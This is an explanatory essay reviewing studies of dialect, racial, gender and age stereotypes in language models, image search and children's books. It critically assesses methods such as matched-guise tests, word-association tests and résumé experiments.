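People may also hide a prejudice when asked about it. Sociolinguists get around this with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence. Sometimes one person makes both recordings, so that differences between speakers can't affect the ratings. In one such experiment, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in African American English than when it was in Standard American English.

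Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique for language models. Their most tightly controlled test used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the original tweet and 1% after the translation, that would show that the model associates laziness with the dialect, since nothing else changed.

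The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard writing could adequately explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and tweets with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

### Adjectives from the 1930s

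The adjectives came from the Princeton surveys that Garg and colleagues used to check stereotypes of Chinese people. Each participant picked the five adjectives on a list that best described an ethnic group. The answers about African Americans became more favourable between the first survey in 1933 and a repeat in 2012.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4. For three older models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5), the five adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These adjectives were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. But survey participants also chose some positive adjectives, such as "musical" and "religious", while the models' lists also included "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive". Across all the models, agreement was strongest with the 1933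 survey and fell with each later one, reaching close to chance for 2012.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any experimentally recorded in people. The comparison is inexact because the survey participants responded to the name of a group, while the models responded to tweets. The study did not ask people to judge the tweets. People reading them today might also choose harsher adjectives than they would for African Americans as a group, and the alibi experiment suggests that some would.

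### Jobs and verdicts

The researchers then asked the models to match speakers with 84 occupations. The occupations least associated with African American English included psychologist, professor and economist, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Less prestigious jobs tended to be more strongly associated with the dialect, but prestige accounted for only 19% of the variation.

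In another test, the models decided hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. They favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured a death sentence over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English.

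These gaps show that dialect alone can change a model's output, but they are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real case file. The models chose conviction most of the time in both dialects, even though a text such as a tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of a crime.

### When the question names the group

The results were very different when the researchers named African Americans explicitly. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the named group were all positive, such as "brilliant", while those for the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with the named group overt and those with the dialect covert.

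The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, to see how post-training contributed. OpenAI trained only GPT-3.5 with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Question | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| About African Americans by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
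| About speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant. The study's abstract correctly says that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, but the gap grew because the overt answers improved, while the covert ones did not measurably change. The comparison also used only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. Model size had a clearer effect. Larger models processed African American English better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice.

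Hofmann and colleagues think this split reflects American society, in which most white people report positive attitudes towards Black people but still make choices, such as where to live, that keep inequality going. The resemblance is weak evidence about people, because the models' split has a simpler explanation. Developers filter openly racist text out of the training data and train models not to give openly racist answers. Even if people's hidden prejudice disappeared, models trained this way on decades of old text could still praise African Americans when the group is named but disparage their dialect.

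### Pairing names with words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split using names and group labels rather than dialect. They began with tests on which GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased. For example, when a question lacked the information needed to answer it, 98% of GPT-4's responses correctly indicated this instead of relying on a stereotype.

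They then gave models the word-pairing version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) that Apsel and Jones later used, in which a model writes one of two names or labels beside each word in a list. In a test about school subjects with the labels "girl" and "boy", the score is

bias = (humanities labelled "girl" / all subjects labelled "girl") + (sciences labelled "boy" / all subjects labelled "boy") − 1

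In one response, GPT-4 wrote "girl" beside seven subjects, of which five were humanities, and "boy" beside seven others, of which five were sciences. The score is

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

In a test with the labels "white" and "black", GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. This gives the maximum score of 1, while random answers average about 0.

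The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes. They report consistent bias for 19 of them, all except the associations with Asian and Hispanic names. The models leaned in favour of gay people, so not every bias was against the marginalised group.

A second test measured bias in decisions. The model wrote short profiles of two people and then gave each of them a role. GPT-4 tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and that her husband, Ben, lead one on management. It was also more likely to recommend a white candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. Across the eight models, biases were weaker in decisions than in word pairing.

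To find out whether one predicted the other, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. A word-pairing score one point higher multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by

e^0.986 = 2.68

This suggests that the word test can indicate a risk of biased decisions. But the decisions involved the same stereotypes as the word lists, and a model that has just written "Ben" beside "management" may simply be repeating that pairing when it makes a decision.

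### What a forced choice can hide

The word test makes the model choose one label for every word, so a high score shows that the model chose consistently but not how strong its preference was. If a model gives "Ben" only a slightly higher probability than "Julia" beside "office", it may still write "Ben" nearly every time. Bai and colleagues remark that people don't link "black" with unpleasant words as consistently as GPT-4 does, but they warn against comparing its scores with IAT scores, which come from reaction times.

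The models gave less biased answers when they did not have to choose between two people. When asked whether a female student should study science, GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Despite this difference, a reader would hardly conclude from these answers that GPT-4 discourages women from studying science.

The measured bias also depends on the label used. Racial biases were strongest with the word "black" and smaller with African names. English speakers also use "black" for moods, magic and markets, so some of its association with unpleasant words may have nothing to do with people. The results for names are better evidence of a racial stereotype because a surname has no such second meaning.

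### Later models

Researchers have since found the same pattern in newer models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked openly, but in most of the word tests they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, applied the test to medical stereotypes, such as whether Black patients follow their doctors' advice. All ten models they tested in mid-2025 were biased on average, and the mean score for race was 0.61.

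In a 2025 study of German, Bui and colleagues asked models to assign adjectives to speakers of Standard German and of regional dialects. The models tended to link the dialects with traits such as being uneducated or careless, and the associations were stronger when the dialect was named than when examples of it were given. Hofmann and colleagues had found the reverse. The difference suggests that post-training may do less to protect groups that have received less public attention than African Americans.

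### Counting the text before the answer

The IAT measures how quickly people respond, whereas the word test records only a model's final choice. Lee and Lai (2025) looked for a measure closer to speed in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*. They counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer.

Each prompt gave the model a rule and one word to sort. For example, the stereotyped rule put men with career and women with family, and the model had to sort a name such as Steve. The other version reversed the rule. The model could work out the correct answer from either rule, so the tests measured whether it wrote more before giving the answer that went against the stereotype. Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five models, basing them on tests that Caliskan and colleagues had used for word embeddings. The table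 shows the number of tests in which each version of the rule produced significantly more text.

| Model | More text when the rule broke the association | No clear difference | More text when the rule followed it | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| o3-mini | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 2 | 0 | 18.7% |
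| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 | 7 | 21.3% |

The difference was largest for o3-mini, which used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the association. All five models also wrote more when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the pattern is not limited to prejudice.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were like the other models' on flowers, musical instruments and age, but it wrote more when a rule about race or gender matched the stereotype. In their abstract, Lee and Lai attribute this to safety mechanisms, and some evidence supports that. In 88% of cases, Claude's reasoning included a discussion of whether the task involved bias, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. Most of the tasks Claude refused had a rule that matched the stereotype.

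Claude mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name 1,231 times when the rule went against the association and 441 times when the rule followed it. But in the race and gender tests, Claude wrote more when the rule followed the association, so mentions of the test don't neatly explain the reversal. Refusals can't explain it either, because Lee and Lai excluded them from the main analysis. In the body of the paper, Lee and Lai leave the cause open, which seems more accurate.

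Nearly all refusals in the study came from the tests of race, in which every rule pairs either Black or white names with unpleasant words. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, so most of them were refusals to pair white names with unpleasant words.

The value of the counts as evidence depends on whether a longer text means more effort. Each token requires more computation, as Lee and Lai point out, but the text may not be what leads the model to its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which cutting half of the reasoning barely affected a model's performance. People taking the IAT are also told to answer as fast as they can, while these models were under no time pressure. The counts are good evidence that a model's processing differs between the two rules, but weaker evidence that the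 difference resembles a person's hesitation.

### Reasoning and the final answer

Reasoning could still make a model's final answers less biased, even if the model writes more before going against a stereotype. Apsel and Jones found such a reduction for some models on the word test. Their clearest evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.1, because they could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. They could also do this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its score barely changed, from 0.519 to 0.491. For OpenAI's models, there was a large drop from 0.413 for GPT-4.1 to 0.130 for o3, but the two may differ in more than reasoning. Jia and colleagues similarly compared two DeepSeek models and found no significant reduction in bias.

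Reasoning alone therefore doesn't remove the bias. Apsel and Jones suggest that it gives a model a chance to apply values from post-training, and that companies instil those values differently. The results for individual stereotypes support this explanation. Reasoning made the most difference to associations between race and guilt, a stereotype widely recognised as harmful, and almost none to associations involving skin tone or body weight. Words such as "dark", "light" and "thin" have everyday meanings unrelated to people, so a model may not treat them as sensitive.

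Apsel and Jones's results for words without social content, such as "cause" and "restore", also fit this explanation. People rate both words as neutral, but writers usually use "cause" with bad things and "restore" with good ones. Models paired "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones, whether or not they reasoned first. Developers have little reason to train models to avoid these associations.

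### Giving people the models' test

In psychology, "implicit" refers to automatic associations, but in research on language models it usually means only that the researcher asked indirectly. Bai and colleagues state that measuring something indirectly doesn't show whether it is conscious or unconscious, in people or in models.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two meanings coincide. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that developed in cities with many migrants. It borrows words, such as "doekoe" (money), from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Moroccan languages, English and others.

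The researchers gave 83 Dutch speakers an IAT that paired Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names such as Mohamed and Thomas. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, a strong association between Straattaal and people with a migration background. The participants also made this association openly, rating Straattaal 45 points higher than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale for migration background.

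Seven models then took Bai and colleagues' word test with 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. All of them showed associations in the same direction as the human participants, but the strength varied widely. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. Straattaal developed among migrants and their children, so associating it with them does not necessarily reflect prejudice against its speakers.

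Oldenhof and colleagues also gave the models' word test to 40 people. The participants' average score was 0.84, and in 100 of 160 attempts they assigned every Straattaal word to the person with a migration background and every standard word to the other. The researchers infer that many participants noticed the two kinds of words and deliberately applied a rule. If so, the test doesn't measure automatic associations even in people, and a model's high score can't be evidence of an automatic process.

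Among people, IAT scores and open ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, while the models' word tests and ratings had a correlation of 0.58. Oldenhof and colleagues also suggest that people may have separate automatic and deliberate processes, whereas a model may draw on the same learned associations for both tasks. This is plausible, but the two correlations are hard to compare. The one for people is based on individuals' noisy scores, while the one for models is based on averages over many prompts. Averaging removes much of the noise, which would tend to raise the correlation.

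Agreement with people also depended on the question. GPT-5.1's ratings of the two varieties correlated at 0.94 with human ratings, the highest of any model. But people rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch, while GPT-5.1's average difference was 10 points. Part of this discrepancy arose because some prompts told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker, which produced much more favourable ratings. Even so, an estimate of how much the Dutch dislike Straattaal could be badly wrong if it relied on the model.

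### Where the associations come from

The training text is the most obvious source of these biases, since GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated African American English with negative traits without any training on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web contains "mock ebonics", in which people parody Black speech. Oldenhof and colleagues cite research showing that filters meant to remove low-quality text discard a disproportionate amount of nonstandard writing. The training text may therefore contain too little writing by dialect speakers themselves, which would distort a model's associations with them even if most writers were fair to them.

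According to Hofmann and colleagues, common collections of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of different dialects equally. This could explain why these covert associations survive post-training unchanged.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that post-training strengthens these biases. They examined models' internal representations and found that when the context was ambiguous, post-trained models tended not to represent race at an early stage, unlike models without such training. They attribute the stronger bias to safeguards not activating when a model hasn't represented race. Bias on the word test fell when they steered models to represent race more strongly. This fits the finding that reasoning helps most with stereotypes that are easy to recognise.

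If a model doesn't represent "black" as a race when it processes the word list, it may choose unpleasant words because of the other meanings of "black". The score would then be a misleading measure of what writers think about Black people. Sun and colleagues still consider the output a racial bias, and someone affected by a model's decision might agree.

Some biases may come from neither source. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new social biases as they explore. Such biases would be evidence only about the models.

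The wording of a test can also change the size of a bias. In the Straattaal study, the models' scores rose by an average of 0.36 when labels identified which words were Straattaal and which names belonged to people with a migration background. The same labels made no difference to people's scores.

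## Women shown as younger than men online and in ChatGPT

Birth dates and censuses record age, so researchers can check the stereotype that associates women with youth against people's actual ages. No comparable records exist of how intelligent or careless the speakers of a dialect are, so researchers can compare a model's stereotypes about them only with people's opinions. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used age records to check images, videos, text and ChatGPT. Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025) reports that the team chose age and gender because it could measure both with confidence across the internet.

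Earlier evidence of discrimination against older women was mixed. Policy reports and interviews with professional women pointed to it in hiring and promotion, but surveys in some organisations found no sign of it, and other research suggested that stereotypes affect older women less than older men. Most studies were small or covered one field, such as film or sport, so it was unclear whether the problem was limited to certain workplaces or existed across the whole culture. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault explains that earlier work had studied the judgment that it is bad to be an older woman. The team first asked the simpler question of whether people picture women in certain jobs as younger at all.

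### Ages in images and videos

The researchers took all 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English. They collected the top 100 Google images for each word in August 2020, along with images from Wikipedia. They hired 6,392 people to judge the faces. Three people looked at each face and placed it in one of seven age bands, such as 25–34 or 35–54.

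Judgments like these could be wrong, so the team also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public, and collections of faces whose ages a computer program had estimated. In total it examined almost 1.4 million images and videos. Women were younger than men in every collection.

| Collection | How the researchers established age | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google, searches such as "doctor" | Human judgment | 0.37 of an age band |
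| Google, searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor" | Human judgment | 0.29 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, the same kinds of people | Human judgment | 0.71 of an age band |
| IMDb, celebrities | Birth dates | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | Birth dates | 3.3 years |
| Google, celebrities | Birth dates | 5.4 years |
| UTK, faces from across the web | Computer program | 5.1 years |

The age bands have different widths, so the first three gaps do not convert easily into years. In another collection of celebrity videos from YouTube, a program classified 33% of the women and 20% of the men as young.

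Make-up and retouching can make a face look younger than it is. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) mentions research in which beauty filters made people look an average of 5.87 years younger. The celebrity data avoid this problem because they use birth dates. But celebrities don't represent people in other jobs well. If film studios mostly hire young actresses, the age gap in IMDb's photographs accurately reflects the film industry. Guilbeault and colleagues agree that the celebrity gaps probably reflect hiring and status in entertainment.

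The celebrity samples also contain far fewer people than photographs. The 149,889 Google photographs show about 1,800 people, roughly 80 each, and extra photographs of the same person add little evidence about women and men in general. The human judgments cover a much wider range of roles. The judges were accurate when tested on faces of known age, and their errors were no larger for one sex than for the other.

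### What the census can check

According to the US census, men and women in the workforce have had similar ages since at least 2009. Workers in occupations with a higher share of women are not younger either. Across 594 occupations in 2023, the correlation between women's share of the workers and the workers' median age was −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The team matched 867 of its Google categories to census occupations but could not compare ages within each occupation, because the census reports men's and women's ages separately only for five broad industries. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year the team examined, but men were older in Google's images. In management, the age gap was larger in the images than in any of those census years.

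An industry average can hide differences between jobs. Suppose female surgeons are on average five years younger than male surgeons, and female bookkeepers five years older than male bookkeepers. If an industry had only these two jobs, with equal numbers of men and women in each and as many surgeons as bookkeepers, it would show no age gap, and accurate images of surgeons would look biased by comparison. Such differences are plausible because women entered professions such as medicine and law in large numbers only in recent decades. The image averages also weight every occupation equally, while the census averages weight occupations by their number of workers. The reversals in three of the five industries are good evidence that Google's images make women look too young overall, but the comparison can't identify which occupations are affected.

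Guilbeault and colleagues also report that the age gap is "starkest" in occupations with higher status and earnings, but the correlations supporting this are small. The table shows the square of each correlation, which is the share of variation explained.

| What the researchers compared with the age gap in Google's images | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Census age gap in the same industry | 0.13 | 1.7% |
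| How 1,002 Americans rated the occupation's status | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Published ratings of the occupation's prestige | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Median earnings | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Pay gap between men and women | 0.04 | 0.2% |

All five correlations are statistically significant, but in a large sample even a tiny correlation can be. The earnings sample is also less informative than its 4,444 data points suggest, because they came from about 750 occupations, which the researchers counted again for each census year while the images stayed the same. Men look older than women slightly more often in well-paid jobs, but a job's pay barely helps to predict whether they will.

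### A very strong correlation in text

Make-up and camera filters can't affect written language, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in text. Their main source was GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI trained mostly on Reddit and the pages its users link to. As with word embeddings, they measured how close each category was to the two ends of a scale. GPT-2 represents a word with different numbers in different sentences, so they built each end from 50 sentences, such as "he is a boy" for the male end and "she is a girl" for the female end. They built a scale from young to old in the same way.

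Across the 3,495 categories, the correlation between being male and being old was 0.87. "Intern", "novice" and "secretary" were among the youngest and most female categories, and "chairman of the board" and "director of research" were among the oldest and most male.

The correlation of 0.87 is much stronger than any in the images, so part of it may come from the method, possibly from the choice of words. For models that give each word a single list of numbers, the researchers defined old age with "adult", "senior" and "elder". "Senior" also describes rank, so a chairman could score as old because of his position. If writers associate men with high rank, the models would then appear to associate men with old age. A longer list that included "elderly" and "retired" gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

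The geometry of the model is harder to rule out. Suppose each category has only two numbers, x and y, and

gender score = x + y

age score = x − y

These scales are at right angles. If x and y vary independently and by the same amount across categories, the two scores have a correlation of zero. But if x has a standard deviation of 4 and y has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is

(4² − 1²) / (4² + 1²) = 15/17 = 0.88

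because x dominates both scores. The number x might track something unrelated to age or gender, such as how formal a word is. Anisotropy, the uneven spread of word vectors, makes this a real possibility. Scoring the same categories on an irrelevant scale, such as hot to cold, would show how much correlation the method produces by itself.

Guilbeault and colleagues found that the result held with different sentences, with adjustments for how common each word is and how many meanings it has, and in eight other models, including GloVe and GPT-4. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model or one word list, but a flaw in the general method could affect all these checks.

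The correlation also compares roles with each other, so it suggests that people write about typically male roles as older, but it doesn't show that they describe female doctors as younger than male doctors. The census offers a closer comparison here than it did for images, because it gives the share of women and the median age for each occupation, and the two are unrelated across occupations. The comparison is still imperfect because many of the 3,495 categories are not jobs.

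### Beliefs after a Google search

In November 2023 the team tested whether such pictures affect what people believe. It recruited a nationally representative sample of 500 Americans, of whom 459 finished the experiment. Each participant worked through 22 occupations from a list of 54 that ranged from mathematician to fashion model.

The researchers randomly assigned some participants to search Google Images for each occupation and upload a picture. These participants recorded whether the picture showed a man or a woman and then estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating the ages and saying which sex was more likely to do each job.

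For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, estimates were 1.75 years lower after uploading a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after uploading a picture of a man. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the two differences from the control group add up to a gap of only 2.39 years.

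Participants associated women with youth even without searching Google. People in the control group gave ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought women usually did, and this gap was 0.84 years wider among those who searched for pictures of the occupations. The 0.84-year difference is a better estimate of how much searching widened the perceived age gap than the 5.46 years given by the expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain.

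Even the 0.84 does not cleanly measure cause and effect, because the researchers assigned the searches at random but participants chose their own pictures. Already imagining programmers as young may make someone more likely to pick a picture of a woman. Assigning the pictures at random would solve this problem. Participants also gave their estimates immediately after uploading, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

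The control group also gave an ideal age for a new employee in each occupation. They gave older ages for the occupations they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58). Guilbeault and colleagues interpret this as a preference for hiring younger women and older men. But people may want a chief executive to be older than a fashion model regardless of sex, and the correlation doesn't compare a man and a woman applying for the same job.

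### Résumés written and scored by ChatGPT

In mid-2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for named applicants. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and how old they sound. With 54 occupations and 20 attempts for each name, this produced

32 × 54 × 20 = 34,560 résumés

Each résumé had to include a date of birth, a graduation date and the number of years of relevant experience. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of experience. When the prompt gave no name and ChatGPT chose the applicant's sex, the men were still 1.3 years older, so the gap didn't depend on the 32 names.

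The researchers then had ChatGPT rate each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.27. With occupation and name held constant, each extra year of age added 0.04 points. At that rate, the average age gap between men and women would change a score by

1.6 × 0.04 = 0.064 points

which is negligible. The difference between the sexes at the same age was larger. Each year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than it raised a woman's, which comes to 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores of all. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports both that ChatGPT gave women's résumés lower scores and that young men scored below young women. The scores clearly did not favour men at every age.

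A difference of about a point could still matter to an employer who ranks many applicants with similar scores. An employer may reasonably prefer an older applicant who has more experience. The extra benefit of age for men is harder to defend, but its cause is uncertain because ChatGPT both wrote and scored the résumés. It may have given older men more impressive careers or scored similar careers differently. Scoring identical résumés under different names would distinguish these explanations.

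The figures reported by Guilbeault and colleagues don't establish their claim that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. The ages in ChatGPT's résumés for women and men differ by 1.6 years, while the ages that people in the control group gave for women's and men's jobs differ by 2.15 years. These gaps measure different things, so they don't show that the model's association is weaker than people's, but they give no reason to think it is stronger.

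It is also unclear where ChatGPT learned the association. Guilbeault told Stanford University that it probably came from text and other data produced by people, but that the source is nearly impossible to trace because companies are secretive about training. According to the paper, Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male, which may affect the text that models learn from. All the census data and participants were American, so the findings may not apply to other countries.

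### Tests of other models

GPT-4o mini is now an old model, and in other hiring tests many models favoured women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models. Ten favoured women, two showed no gap, and only GPT-3.5-turbo, which is older than GPT-4o mini, favoured men. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used a Japanese setting, five models scored résumés with women's names higher than equally strong ones with men's names, although the difference for one model was not statistically significant.

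Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. The experiment separated bias in writing from bias in scoring. The average gap between women's and men's scores was close to zero, but women scored lower than men in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones.

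In *BiasLab* (2026), nine of ten models leaned towards hiring older workers, but the effects were mostly small and the test did not separate men from women. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and other models write German résumés. Word choice still revealed the applicant's sex after the researchers removed names and gendered word forms. They set every applicant's age at 40, so the study can't show whether the models would have made the women younger. It is unclear whether current chatbots still portray women as younger than men.

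The evidence is more direct for image generators. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 20 occupations, requesting each picture twice from the same random starting point and changing only "man" to "woman". Women looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation, and the average age gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across the four generators. The gap also appeared in portraits of people with no stated job.

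In three of the four image generators, the age gap grew with an occupation's pay. The correlations ranged in strength from 0.51 to 0.65, compared with 0.11 for Google's images, but they were based on only 20 occupations. Another program estimated the ages, and it may underestimate the ages of smiling people, whom the generators more often drew as women. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used a thematic analysis of more than 750 images and also found that DALL·E 3 and Ideogram portrayed women as younger and underrepresented older women.

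Some of this age gap may come from a general tendency to make characters young. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1. When the request didn't mention an age, the main character was usually a young adult, and middle-aged characters were largely absent. To separate this tendency from a stereotype about women, researchers would have to compare the ages of the men and women in such stories.

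### Skin colour in children's books

*What We Teach About Race and Gender* (Adukia, Eble and colleagues, 2023) used software to find the faces in American children's books from the past century, pick out the skin and measure its colour. On average, children had lighter skin than adults, although there is no firm biological reason for this. A reader would be unlikely to notice the pattern in a single book, where one child may be paler than a parent for many reasons. An illustrator's style or the lighting in a scene can affect the measurement, but it isn't obvious why either would make children in particular look lighter. Illustrators may associate pale colours with innocence, though measurements of the pictures can't show what they had in mind.

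## Animal characters in children's stories, and how models amplify or reverse a pattern

For The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), Melanie Walsh of the University of Washington and three data journalists read about 300 popular picture books and recorded the gender of every important animal character. They took roughly 30 books from each decade since 1950, plus some older ones, choosing those with the most ratings on the book site Goodreads. They judged gender only from the text, so a bear in a bow tie counted as male only if the text used "he", "Mr" or something similar. Of more than 800 characters, 66.1% were male and 31.3% were female. Among the animals that appeared in at least ten books, only birds, ducks and cats were more often female than male.

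Walsh told Seattle's Child that the books had not felt so male-dominated when the team read them one at a time. But researchers already knew about the bias. Publishers Weekly mentions a 1987 study in which mothers reading aloud called animals of unstated gender male 95% of the time.

The team then asked 1,327 people to continue a story in which an animal, such as a bear, announces a trip to the river. The opening stopped as the animal arrived and didn't mention its gender. Each person got one of seven animals, and nobody knew the study was about gender. People wrote "he" in 39.8% of the stories and "she" in 13.4%. The rest used "it" or "they", or repeated the animal's name. No animal was more often female than male, although 578 of the participants said they were women and 413 said they were men. The participants were readers of The Pudding, so they may not be typical of the public.

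In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six language models almost the same story opening. They varied the animal, its destination and the randomness of the models' answers, and collected 23,800 stories.

| Who wrote the stories | Male | Female | Neutral or no pronoun | Male share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of popular books | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 68% |
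| Survey participants | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |
| Six language models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 95% |

The last figure comes from 9,673 stories with a male animal and 513 with a female one:

9,673 / (9,673 + 513) = 95%

The books' 2.6% isn't comparable with the other figures in its column, because it leaves out animals that the text referred to only by name. It is also easier to avoid pronouns in three sentences than in a whole book.

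Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character. But the survey used only the river setting, while the models' stories were also set on a farm, in a kitchen and in a store. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female, so 92% of the animals with a gender were male. Comparing only river stories is fairer, and there the models were about five times less likely than people to write about a female animal and also less likely to write about a male one.

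A program worked out which pronouns referred to the animal. When the researchers checked 200 stories by hand, a fifth of those the program had labelled female were wrongly labelled, so the true share of female animals may be lower than 2.2%. These counts also don't measure how the models portray female characters. Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues found in *Biased Tales* that AI-written children's stories contained 55% more details about appearance when the main character was a girl instead of a boy.

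### Whether neutrality explains the missing females

The models differed a great deal, including two from the same company, OpenAI.

| Model | Male | Female | Neutral or no pronoun | Male share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 93% |
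| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 97% |

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers teach models during post-training to stay neutral when a character's gender is unclear, and that this has almost erased female animals from the models' stories. They have no direct evidence for this. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh says of the companies' models that "we can only poke at them from the outside". Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be a better test.

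Avoiding gender also can't explain the 95% by itself. If a model replaced "he" and "she" with "it" equally often, the ratio of males to females would stay the same. OLMo 3 avoided gender more often than any other model, but the male share of its gendered characters was close to the survey's 75%. Gemini and GPT-5.1 avoided gender less often than people did, and almost all their gendered characters were male.

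The results for individual animals suggest another explanation: the models may favour whichever answer is most common among people. In the river stories, people left 64% of birds and 53% of cats without a gender, and the models left 99% and 89%. For dogs, people's most common answer was "he" by a tiny margin, and the models moved towards it, leaving 36% without a gender against people's 43%. "She" was never the most common answer for any animal, so a model that favours common answers would rarely use it, even if no developer had tried to make the model neutral. This explanation is also incomplete, because people most often called bears and rabbits "he", but the models were more neutral than people about both.

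### How a majority becomes a certainty

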